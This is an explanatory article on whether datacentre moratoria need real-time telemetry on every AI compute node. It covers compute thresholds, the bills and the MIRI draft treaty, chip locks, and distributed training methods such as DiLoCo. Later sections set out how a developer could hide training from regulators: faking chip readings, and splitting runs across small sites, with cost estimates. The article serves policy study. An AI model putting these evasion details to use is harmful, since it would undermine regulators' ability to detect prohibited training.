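# Real-time monitoring of every AI compute node: what it would involve and whether datacentre moratoria depend on it

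## Compute, nodes and the case for monitoring all of them

Real-time monitoring of AI compute, or processing power, is a proposed form of regulation in which the hardware that trains and runs AI models would continuously report its activity to a government or an international inspectorate. The proposal matters most for datacentre moratoria, which are temporary or indefinite halts on building datacentres or on using them for specified AI work. A moratorium stops activity at large, visible sites. The argument for monitoring every chip is that, if developers can do the same work on hardware scattered over many small sites, a moratorium without such monitoring stops very little.

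### Chips, nodes and clusters

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models run on. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images and AI researchers adopted in the early 2010s. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware, uses the term only for high-end, datacentre-grade chips, which excludes the processors in phones and games consoles.

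A node is one self-contained unit of hardware, from a single server to a small group of servers on one site. A cluster is a set of nodes with connections fast enough for all of them to work on one job. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that links inside a modern datacentre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, about four thousand times the 100 megabits per second of a consumer internet line. Besides getting faster connections, developers like to keep their chips together for practical reasons, such as having the maintenance staff in one building.

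The two main jobs these chips do are training and inference. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the chips run text or other data through the model (the forward pass), compare the output with the right answer, and then work back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass). Inference means running a finished model, and needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much per unit of data as inference. A larger difference is that training a leading model ties thousands of chips to a single job, whereas a copy of the finished model can run on a small amount of hardware anywhere. Sastry and colleagues conclude that regulators will find it very hard to identify every deployment of a model, and that rules on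 deployment therefore need to be combined with rules on development.

### Measuring scale

Computing work is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's size is its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second. Hardware is commonly compared with NVIDIA's H100, a datacentre GPU. At the 16-bit precision often used for training, an H100 performs at most 989 trillion FLOP per second. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) uses this figure to convert other hardware into "H100-equivalents". Sixteen H100-equivalents total 15,824 trillion FLOP per second, whichever chips supply them.

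Two formulas connect hardware to training runs, and the European Commission (2025) sets out both in its guidelines for model developers. The first starts from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. One model in the guidelines took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, which at 50% utilisation gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The second formula is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data. The six comes from two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

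The first formula can also be used to estimate how much hardware it takes to reach a legal threshold. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP and forty years to reach 10^25. Reaching 10^25 in ninety days would take about 2,600 H100s at the same speed. A small site could not undermine a rule about very large models on its own, but small sites working together might.

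### Why regulators turned to compute

AI development needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, and civil liberties limit how closely a state may track people. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues give four properties that make them easier to govern.

Specialised AI chips are detectable, at least in bulk, because a leading training run needs thousands of them in a building that draws a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 datacentres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023, though the number has presumably grown a good deal since. The chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others off it, and two users cannot have the same capacity at the same time. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their speed, memory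 and bandwidth. Few firms make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Detectability, the first of these properties, has limits. An operator might put a datacentre underground or inside another industrial plant. Finding a datacentre also does not reveal which models are inside it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that, to learn this, the owners would have to monitor and report how their customers use the machines, and separate AI work from the other work that most datacentres host. Monitoring every node would require much more than detectability in their sense, because it involves observing what the machines are doing as well as finding the buildings.

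### The thresholds and who does the counting

Lawmakers have so far used compute mainly to decide which models attract duties, by setting thresholds for the total compute used in training. The table lists the main thresholds and the number of H100s needed to reach each one in a ninety-day run at 50% utilisation.

| Rule | Status | Training threshold | What follows above it | H100s for a 90-day run |
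|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; notification, evaluation, incident reporting | 2,600 |
| California SB 53 | Enacted 2025 | 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting; penalties of up to $1 million | 26,000 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025, then revoked | 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report to the federal government | 26,000 |
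| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Proposed 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition; monitoring from 10^22 | 260 |

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Rahman also works there. The treaty is by far the most restrictive of the four, and the only one that would require owners to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents.

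In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, however, it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Enforcement of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated this October.

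None of the rules in force depends on a meter. Under the EU's guidelines a developer estimates its own training compute before the main run begins, by any method it likes, so long as it judges the result accurate to within 30%. If the total will pass 10^25, the developer notifies the Commission within two weeks. A developer whose true figure was 1.2 × 10^25 could estimate 0.95 × 10^25 in good faith and stay inside the margin. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so there is a penalty behind the number. There is no independent measurement behind it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds the same in the EU, US and British arrangements: all rely on self-reported figures, and no government has set up a technical means of checking that the figures are right or that developers have disclosed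 every relevant run. (The British arrangement is voluntary altogether.)

Better instruments would only partly close this gap. The European Commission tells developers to count compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard, but lets them leave out failed experiments, safety evaluations and the training of any larger "parent" model they distilled the new one from. A perfect counter on every chip would record all of this work alike, so someone would still have to decide which of it belonged to which model.

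### The argument for watching every node

Self-reporting may do for companies that want to sell models openly in Europe or California. It is a weak foundation for a rule that a developer has strong reasons to break, and a moratorium is such a rule. A company that faces a reporting duty can file the report and carry on training. A company that faces a prohibition has no lawful way to carry on, so concealment is worth far more to it. With that in mind, the case for universal monitoring goes as follows in its strongest form:

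1. A rule on AI training restrains only those developers whose training the regulator can detect.
2. Regulators can detect large training runs today because such runs occupy large sites.
3. Developers can now divide a large run among sites too small to attract notice.
4. Seen from outside, a small site that trains a prohibited model looks like any other small site with computers in it. Knowing where the chips are is therefore not enough. The regulator has to know what they are doing.
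5. Evaders will move to whatever hardware the regulator does not watch. So the regulator must watch all of it, and continuously.

The second step has the firmest support. Rahman argues that frontier-scale datacentres cannot be hidden, because power-grid data and satellite images reveal them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says that AI projects are visible today because frontier training needs many thousands of chips, and warns that this could change. The third step relies on distributed training, in which one model is trained on hardware at several sites. Newer methods allow this over ordinary internet connections. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could exceed every threshold in the table this way, though the hardware for the highest thresholds would cost billions of dollars. On the fourth step, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead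 Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) states that registering and locating chips is insufficient unless the regulator also understands what the chips are doing.

The argument is weakest at its first and last steps. Step 1 is too absolute. Tax law restrains most people even though tax authorities do not see every transaction, because a moderate chance of being caught and a heavy penalty are enough to deter them. A moratorium needs a chance of detection high enough to deter the few organisations able to train a large model. How high depends on the harm a single undetected run could do. Someone who thinks one such run might be catastrophic, as MIRI's researchers do, will accept a much lower risk of undetected runs than someone who wants to relieve the local electricity grid.

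Step 5 is the biggest leap in the argument. Evaders could use any node, but it does not follow that a regulator must watch every node, let alone in real time. Rahman, whose work supplies much of the evidence for step 3, does not draw that conclusion and instead proposes whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and registration limits that take account of memory as well as speed. Barnett and Scher, who want the world to build the means of halting AI, list which compute would need monitoring after a halt as an open research question. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing out of such schemes entirely.

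### Four demands in one phrase

Telemetry means measurements that hardware reports automatically about its own state. "Real-time telemetry across all nodes" combines four requirements, though it sounds like one: coverage, detail, speed and trustworthiness. A regulator can meet or relax each separately.

Proposals differ enormously in coverage, meaning which chips fall under the scheme. Executive Order 14110 asked cloud companies to report clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed. Ansari takes this description as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable. The MIRI draft treaty starts at 16 chips, more than six thousand times lower, and "all nodes" taken literally has no lower limit.

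Monitoring schemes can differ in how much detail the hardware reports. In the least detailed, a regulator might receive one electricity reading for a whole building, or the chip-hours on a cloud company's bills. Rahman and Tajdari use nine readings from each GPU, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic in and out of the chip. None of these exposes the model or its training data. A scheme could collect more, up to the code itself, but would reveal more confidential information as it did so.

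People tend to use "speed" to mean both how often the hardware takes a measurement and how soon that measurement reaches the regulator. In Rahman and Tajdari's work, the hardware takes a measurement once a second. A node could take readings that often but store them and send them to the regulator once a month. Whether that would be too late depends on how long a prohibited run lasts and what the regulator could do to interrupt it.

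Operators may also be able to fake the readings, because software under their control reads the counters on today's chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) treats this as the main weakness of on-chip telemetry, ahead of any error in interpreting the numbers. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) likewise starts from the problem that current GPUs offer little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced owner can modify the chips. The problem is manageable for a cloud company watching its tenants, since the tenants do not control the machines. It is much more serious when the owner of the machines has something to hide, as would often be the case under a moratorium.

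Real arrangements already mix the four in different proportions. A cloud company's billing records are prompt and fairly detailed, but they cover only the company's own hardware, and the regulator has to trust the company to report them accurately. An electrical probe that an auditor owns and attaches to a server is harder for the operator to falsify and can take millions of readings a second, but it measures only one quantity, while the chip's own counters report several, and someone has to install it in person. A sealed meter that an inspector opens every three months could be highly trustworthy but would not be real-time.

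## What datacentre moratoria forbid and what each must observe

What a moratorium forbids determines how much coverage, detail, speed and trustworthiness a regulator needs from monitoring. Some proposals called "datacentre moratoria" forbid construction. Others forbid developing certain kinds of AI system in any building, or cap the compute that may go into a model. A neighbour with a view of the site can spot a breach of a construction ban, but not a breach of the other rules.

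| Proposal | What it forbids | What a breach looks like | What an enforcer must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local ballot measures, November 2026 | Building datacentres, or datacentres above a set size | Building without permission | Planning applications, building work, grid connections |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US bill) | Building or upgrading AI datacentres; exporting hardware to countries without similar laws | New construction, new equipment in an old hall, a shipment abroad | The same, plus purchase records and the end use of exports |
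| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US bill) | Superintelligence; for now, also training at 10^25 FLOP or more | A large training run, or a model with forbidden abilities | How much compute went into each model, and what the model can do |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP; undeclared clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | A prohibited run, or a hidden cluster | Where every such cluster is and what it is running |
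| Compute Pause Button | Training above a cap, for example 10^25 FLOP | A chip with a disabled lock, or one missing from the register | Who holds each chip, and whether its lock still works |

### Halts on construction

The national proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 25 March. It would stop the building and upgrading of AI datacentres across the United States until Congress passes laws on AI safety, on workers' share of the gains from AI, and on the effects of datacentres on electricity bills and the environment. The moratorium would have no fixed term, because one of those laws would have to end it expressly.

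The bill counts a site as an AI datacentre if it meets either of two tests. The first is that somebody uses the site to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. The second is that the site can draw more than 20 megawatts and is designed either to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or to cool the hardware with liquid. A server with eight H100s draws about ten kilowatts, so two in a rack would reach the 20-kilowatt threshold. An official can check the second test from engineering drawings and an application for a grid connection, before the building is finished and without knowing what software the owner plans to run.

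However, a site could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP with far less than 20 megawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling, so a 20-megawatt site could hold about 14,000 of them. Reaching the threshold in ninety days would take 2,600 H100s, which would need less than four megawatts. The bill could cover a site of that size only through the words "at scale", and an official would have to find out what the machines are for to apply those words.

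Owners of existing datacentres could keep operating them and train whatever they liked there, but could not upgrade them. The bill leaves unclear whether "upgrading" includes replacing old chips with faster ones. If it does, satellites could not detect those upgrades, because new chips do not change the outside of a building. An inspector would have to check delivery records or go inside, but would only be counting equipment, and a visit every few months would be enough.

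The bill gives the Secretary of Energy suitable powers for this: to issue subpoenas, ask written questions, carry out inspections and make future permits depend on compliance. The Secretary would also publish a quarterly report on each AI datacentre, covering its energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages, financing and other items, none of which concerns what the chips compute.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither version has become law. PBS reported in March that the proposal was unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, 2026). Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have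 to reintroduce them.

Local halts have done much better. Voters in November's midterm elections passed 46 of 47 measures restricting datacentres, according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Trapnell's earlier *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) covered 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Four Ohio communities, including Sunbury, banned datacentres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned datacentres outright. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. The one measure that failed, in Harwood, North Dakota, would have added extra reviews for industrial projects.

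Planning offices can enforce all of this with the tools they already have. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes the Ohio measures as new zoning rules, challenges to rezoning decisions and amendments to city charters. The threshold determines what the enforcer must check: the electricity company's figures for a limit in megawatts, or the developer's budget and contracts for a limit in dollars. An outright ban on datacentres does not require anyone to tell an AI datacentre from an ordinary one. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for statewide pauses, so wider halts may follow.

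Training on scattered small sites would hardly defeat the local measures. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water and electricity demand, land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. A developer who responded to Sunbury's ban by putting sixteen H100s in each of a thousand offices around the country would have given Sunbury what it wanted, since sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, too little to strain any town's grid. A site just under the 25-megawatt limit could hold about 18,000 H100s, enough to reach nearly seven times the EU's threshold in ninety days, but that does not matter to these voters because their rule was never meant to limit the size of models.

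The Sanders bill is harder to place, because its stated reasons go well beyond electricity. Its findings quote warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Judged against that danger, scattered training matters a great deal, but the bill does not prohibit training of any kind, so a developer who wants to train a huge model has no need to scatter anything. It can use the datacentres it already has, quite lawfully. (A developer that did build a scattered network might still fall under the bill, which treats "otherwise connected sites" with one owner as a single datacentre. Whether an internet connection is enough would be a question for the courts.)

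### Bans on kinds of AI

In September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, put forward a much more direct rule. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, which it defines as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also covers any system that somebody could easily modify to reach human level. It is broad enough that some models now on sale might arguably meet it.

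The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that firms would submit plans before developing a system and need final approval before releasing it to the public. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to twenty years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that ordinarily means compulsory dissolution.

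The temporary pause and the permanent ban require different evidence. To catch a breach of the pause, the department has to know how much compute went into a model. Suppose a company runs 2,600 H100s at half speed for ninety days. It does nothing wrong if the chips spend that time answering customers' questions, but if they spend it training one model, the company reaches 10^25 FLOP and its managers may go to prison. The building, the chips and the electricity bill could be much the same in both cases. Permits and satellite images would help the department identify suspects, but to find out how the chips were used it would need internal records, a witness, or measurements from the machines.

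The permanent ban depends on what a model can do. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Chip measurements cannot show whether a model has any of these characteristics. Total compute gives a rough idea of how capable a model may be, but two models trained with the same amount can differ widely in their abilities, so somebody has to test the finished model. Even if a government could perfectly meter every chip in the country, it would still have to do most of the work of enforcing this ban.

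According to the sponsors' summary, the new agency would monitor frontier AI systems "at all stages of the lifecycle for dangerous capabilities". It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. This monitoring applies to models, and the summary does not mention meters on chips or a register of hardware. Officials could do much of the monitoring by testing models at the companies that submit plans, but they would still have to find the companies that submit none.

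The bill has not passed and, like the moratorium bill, will lapse in January. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans controlled in September. Giella reports that Sanders was still asking the Senate for a pause and a ban after the midterms.

### A treaty cap on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, with the United States and China as its leading members. A developer would need approval for each training run between 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and 10^24 FLOP, where the ban starts. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have released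 many of these for anyone to download, so a treaty cannot recall them and can at most limit how much people improve them.

To get approval for a training run, the developer would hand over its training code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, and would have to agree in writing before the run began. The treaty's technical body could then ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities looked worrying.

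All this works only if developers cannot train elsewhere, so the draft also controls the hardware. Within 120 days, each country would have to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Chips count as a cluster if they share a site, if they have fast links, or if an operator has networked them "to perform workloads together". Under the last criterion, fifty small sites that train one model over the internet would break the law just as one large undeclared site would, though the criterion does not ensure that they would be detected.

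The treaty requires continuous verification of what the chips in declared facilities are doing. Possible methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning samples of the declared work. Scher and colleagues do not trust remote monitoring yet, because owners could probably exploit security flaws in today's chips to get round it. They expect robust on-chip mechanisms to need two to five more years of development. Until then, they would put people on site and require owners to switch the chips off where that gives too little assurance.

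The treaty requires such close monitoring because it allows chips to keep running, so inspectors have to be able to tell permitted work from prohibited work. Scher and colleagues allow this so that people can keep the benefits of existing models. A government that wanted only to prevent training could instead destroy the chips, or seal them and check now and then that they were still off.

Even this treaty does not cover most nodes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at 8-bit precision would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. (The four years given earlier assumed 16-bit precision, which halves the chips' rated speed.) Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They estimate that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that sites with 10,000 probably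 are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent for setting limits according to what can be detected. It left underground nuclear tests legal because other countries could not reliably detect them.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. To keep the same level of safety, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. If this trend continued for long enough, home computers would become dangerous, and the safety argument for monitoring every node would then be correct. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft instead restricts research into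 better training algorithms, including methods for distributed training outside monitored facilities. They concede that restrictions on research are controversial and usually unwise, but a government that refused to impose them would have to either accept a growing risk from small clusters or keep expanding its monitoring.

The treaty is still a researchers' draft. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they propose building up to it in stages.

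### Locks on the chips

A related proposal, the "Compute Pause Button", relies more on prevention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of controls that would make training above a certain size technically impossible as well as illegal. The paper gives 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster as examples of the limits regulators have in mind.

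Some of the controls would sit in the chip itself. A FLOP cap would stop a chip, or a group of chips, after a set amount of computation. With offline licensing, a chip would run only while it held a valid digital licence that the owner had to renew. A fixed-set restriction would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a small, predetermined group of others, to prevent anyone from assembling thousands of them into a training cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues combine these measures with a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, export controls and limits on production. They compare the combination to income tax, in which employers withhold most of the money in advance and auditors check the rest afterwards.

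If the locks worked, regulators would need far less information than under the MIRI treaty. They would have to know who held each chip and whether anyone had tampered with it, but they would not need continuous readings of its work. But the chips now in use do not have these locks, and Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware parts of their plan are not ready for deployment. They also think the plan would probably fail if any of its three parts (the locks, chip tracking and legal controls) were missing. A moratorium that began next year would therefore have to manage without the Pause Button.

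### Existing datacentres and foreign ones

Some of the sharpest criticism of construction halts comes from people who want AI development stopped. Leahy and Alfour wrote *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* for ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. They oppose a ban on new datacentres in the United States, arguing that it would not prevent superintelligence and would weaken the country.

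Leahy and Alfour argue that a moratorium would not stop AI development, because AI companies want datacentres only as a means to it. If the companies cannot build more, they will spend the money on better algorithms and get more out of the datacentres they already have. Their example is GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs about $73. Companies could also build in other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates or China. Even if American companies did neither, Chinese ones such as Alibaba would carry on. Leahy and Alfour also argue that, because AI has military and economic uses, a country that gave up new datacentres alone would be disarming in the hope that its rivals would follow. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

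The Senate bill partly addresses relocation. It would ban the export of computing hardware for AI datacentres, or for large-scale training and deployment, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress. Hardly any country would qualify at first, since the United States has not passed such laws. The ban would make it much harder for a company to ship its chips to the Gulf, but it would not affect chips already there, and nothing in the bill stops an American company from renting them. Because so many chips are made in Taiwan, the ban's effect would also depend heavily on how far American export law covers goods made abroad. And because the ban applies to particular uses, officials would have to know what a foreign buyer did with the hardware, so the bill's export terms require more knowledge of how people use chips than its domestic terms do.

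One reply to the argument about algorithms is that finding better ones also takes compute. Researchers have to test their ideas, and some improvements show their full value only in large training runs. Researchers at MIT FutureTech found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient in runs of 3 × 10^16. A laboratory confined to small runs would have seen much less reason to switch. The GPT-2 figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a cost in dollars falls when chips get cheaper as well as when algorithms improve, and a construction halt would leave companies with the chips they had. Scarcer compute would therefore probably slow research, though by how much is uncertain, and a company could free a great many chips for experiments if it stopped selling its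 existing models.

Leahy and Alfour are right that slowing AI development is not the same as stopping it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what other countries do in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else caught up. The bill to ban superintelligence has the same problem. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, and the bill instructs the new department to seek one.

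More domestic monitoring would not close either of these gaps. With live readings from every chip in the United States, an American regulator could see companies training lawfully in their existing datacentres but could not see a cluster in Abu Dhabi. To stop training in existing datacentres, Congress would have to prohibit the training itself. Restricting foreign clusters would require an agreement with other governments or control over the supply of chips.

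## Training outside large datacentres

The case for monitoring every node depends on whether developers can divide a large training run among small sites. Until a few years ago they could not, because the chips exchanged so much data during training that only short, fast cables could carry it. Newer methods need far less communication, and developers have used them to train working models over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still much less capable than the best ones trained in large datacentres.

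### Why training normally needs fast links

At each training step, the chips process a batch of data and calculate a gradient, which indicates how to adjust the model's parameters. A developer with several sites can use data parallelism, keeping a full copy of the model at each site and dividing the batch between them. The sites then average their gradients and make the same adjustment to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

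A gradient has one number for each parameter, so at every step each site must send and receive about as much data as the whole model contains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives an example based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters and about 235,000 training steps. Suppose each number takes 32 bits and the connection carries 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed for a home. Sending and receiving one gradient would take:

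2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) ≈ 716,000 seconds

That is about eight days for one step, and 5,000 years for the whole run.

Large companies can get round this with better cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the datacentres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. On a smaller scale, NVIDIA has trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two datacentres 1,000 kilometres apart, at over 96% of the speed of a single site.

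Companies split training across several sites to find enough electricity. This would be a poor way to hide a training run, because even the smallest of the 23 sites Epoch AI considered would draw 300 megawatts, and connecting the sites would mean digging trenches for cable. Splitting training weakens local construction bans, since a company that cannot build one huge campus in Ohio can build several smaller ones in other states and use them together.

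### Communicating less often

The alternative is to exchange less data. In local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method), which Stich introduced in 2019, each site takes many training steps alone before it averages its parameters with the others. If the sites average once every H steps, communication falls by a factor of H. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between averages, and the average of several good models can be worse than any of them. Rahman compares this to two copies descending parallel valleys, whose average might be on the hill in between.

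DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, is a refinement that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, and ends with slightly different parameters, θ_m.
3. Each site calculates the difference θ − θ_m, which records how far it has moved and in which direction.
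4. The sites average their differences. With M sites, the average is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θ_m).
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. All sites then restart from the result.

The outer optimiser has momentum, so it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), this gives much better models than plain averaging. Sites can work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of performance.

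In the DeepSeek example, exchanging data only once every 500 steps would cut the communication time from 5,000 years to ten. That is still too long, so developers also shrink the messages. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 4 would cut the time further, to about fifteen months. Developers can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round.

Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and synchronises them one at a time while the chips keep training. This spreads out the traffic, so the chips rarely have to wait for the network.

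Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April, lets sites train a model together without keeping pace with each other. A central program collects fragments of the model from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and sends back the updated version. If one site fails, the others continue. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the method matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. In their simulation of a run on 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, it spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue.

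*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, more than twenty times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed. The links ran between professional datacentres and carried two to five gigabits per second, at least twenty times as much as a 100-megabit consumer line, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about training in offices and back rooms. But it shows that a leading AI company has ordinary commercial reasons to improve these methods, such as coping with broken chips and using idle ones. The methods will probably keep improving unless governments restrict the research, as MIRI's draft treaty would.

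### What the simulator estimates

Rahman asks how far a well-funded developer could get with these methods in deliberately difficult conditions. Every site stays below 16 H100-equivalents, the treaty's limit for unregistered clusters. The sites communicate at 100 megabits per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second, and the run can last about two years. A simulator fitted to published experiments then calculates two quantities:

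C_local = C_raw × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_raw is all the arithmetic that the chips do in training. C_local, the local-equivalent compute, is the amount that would have achieved the same result in a single cluster. The efficiency η is a number between 0 and 1 that combines several losses. Averaging less often lowers efficiency by between 2% and 10%, and compressing the messages lowers it by about 1%. The largest loss usually comes from the differences between the copies. The factor for this loss alone is between 0.15 and 0.90 in most of Rahman's scenarios, and it falls as the number of copies rises.

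C_quality also includes a factor, χ, that accounts for the compute wasted on a badly sized model. For any amount of compute there is a best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which researchers call "Chinchilla-optimal" after a 2022 DeepMind model. A small site lacks the memory to hold a very large model, so a developer who adds more sites ends up training a model of much the same size on more and more data. Each extra token then improves the model less.

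The table gives Rahman's cheapest arrangement for each threshold. The raw compute comes from dividing C_local by η.

| Target | Sites | Hardware cost | Raw compute | η | Local-equivalent compute | χ | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.98 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.37 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 0.63 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
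| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 0.39 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 0.21 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The 10^24 case barely counts as distributed training, because it needs only two sites and wastes little compute. In the 10^25 case, the chips perform 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying by 0.37 leaves 1.0 × 10^25, and multiplying that by 0.63 leaves about 6.4 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the operations performed. In the 10^26 case, only a twelfth is left. The developer there spends more than 120 times as much on hardware as in the 10^25 case and gets about three times as much quality-adjusted compute.

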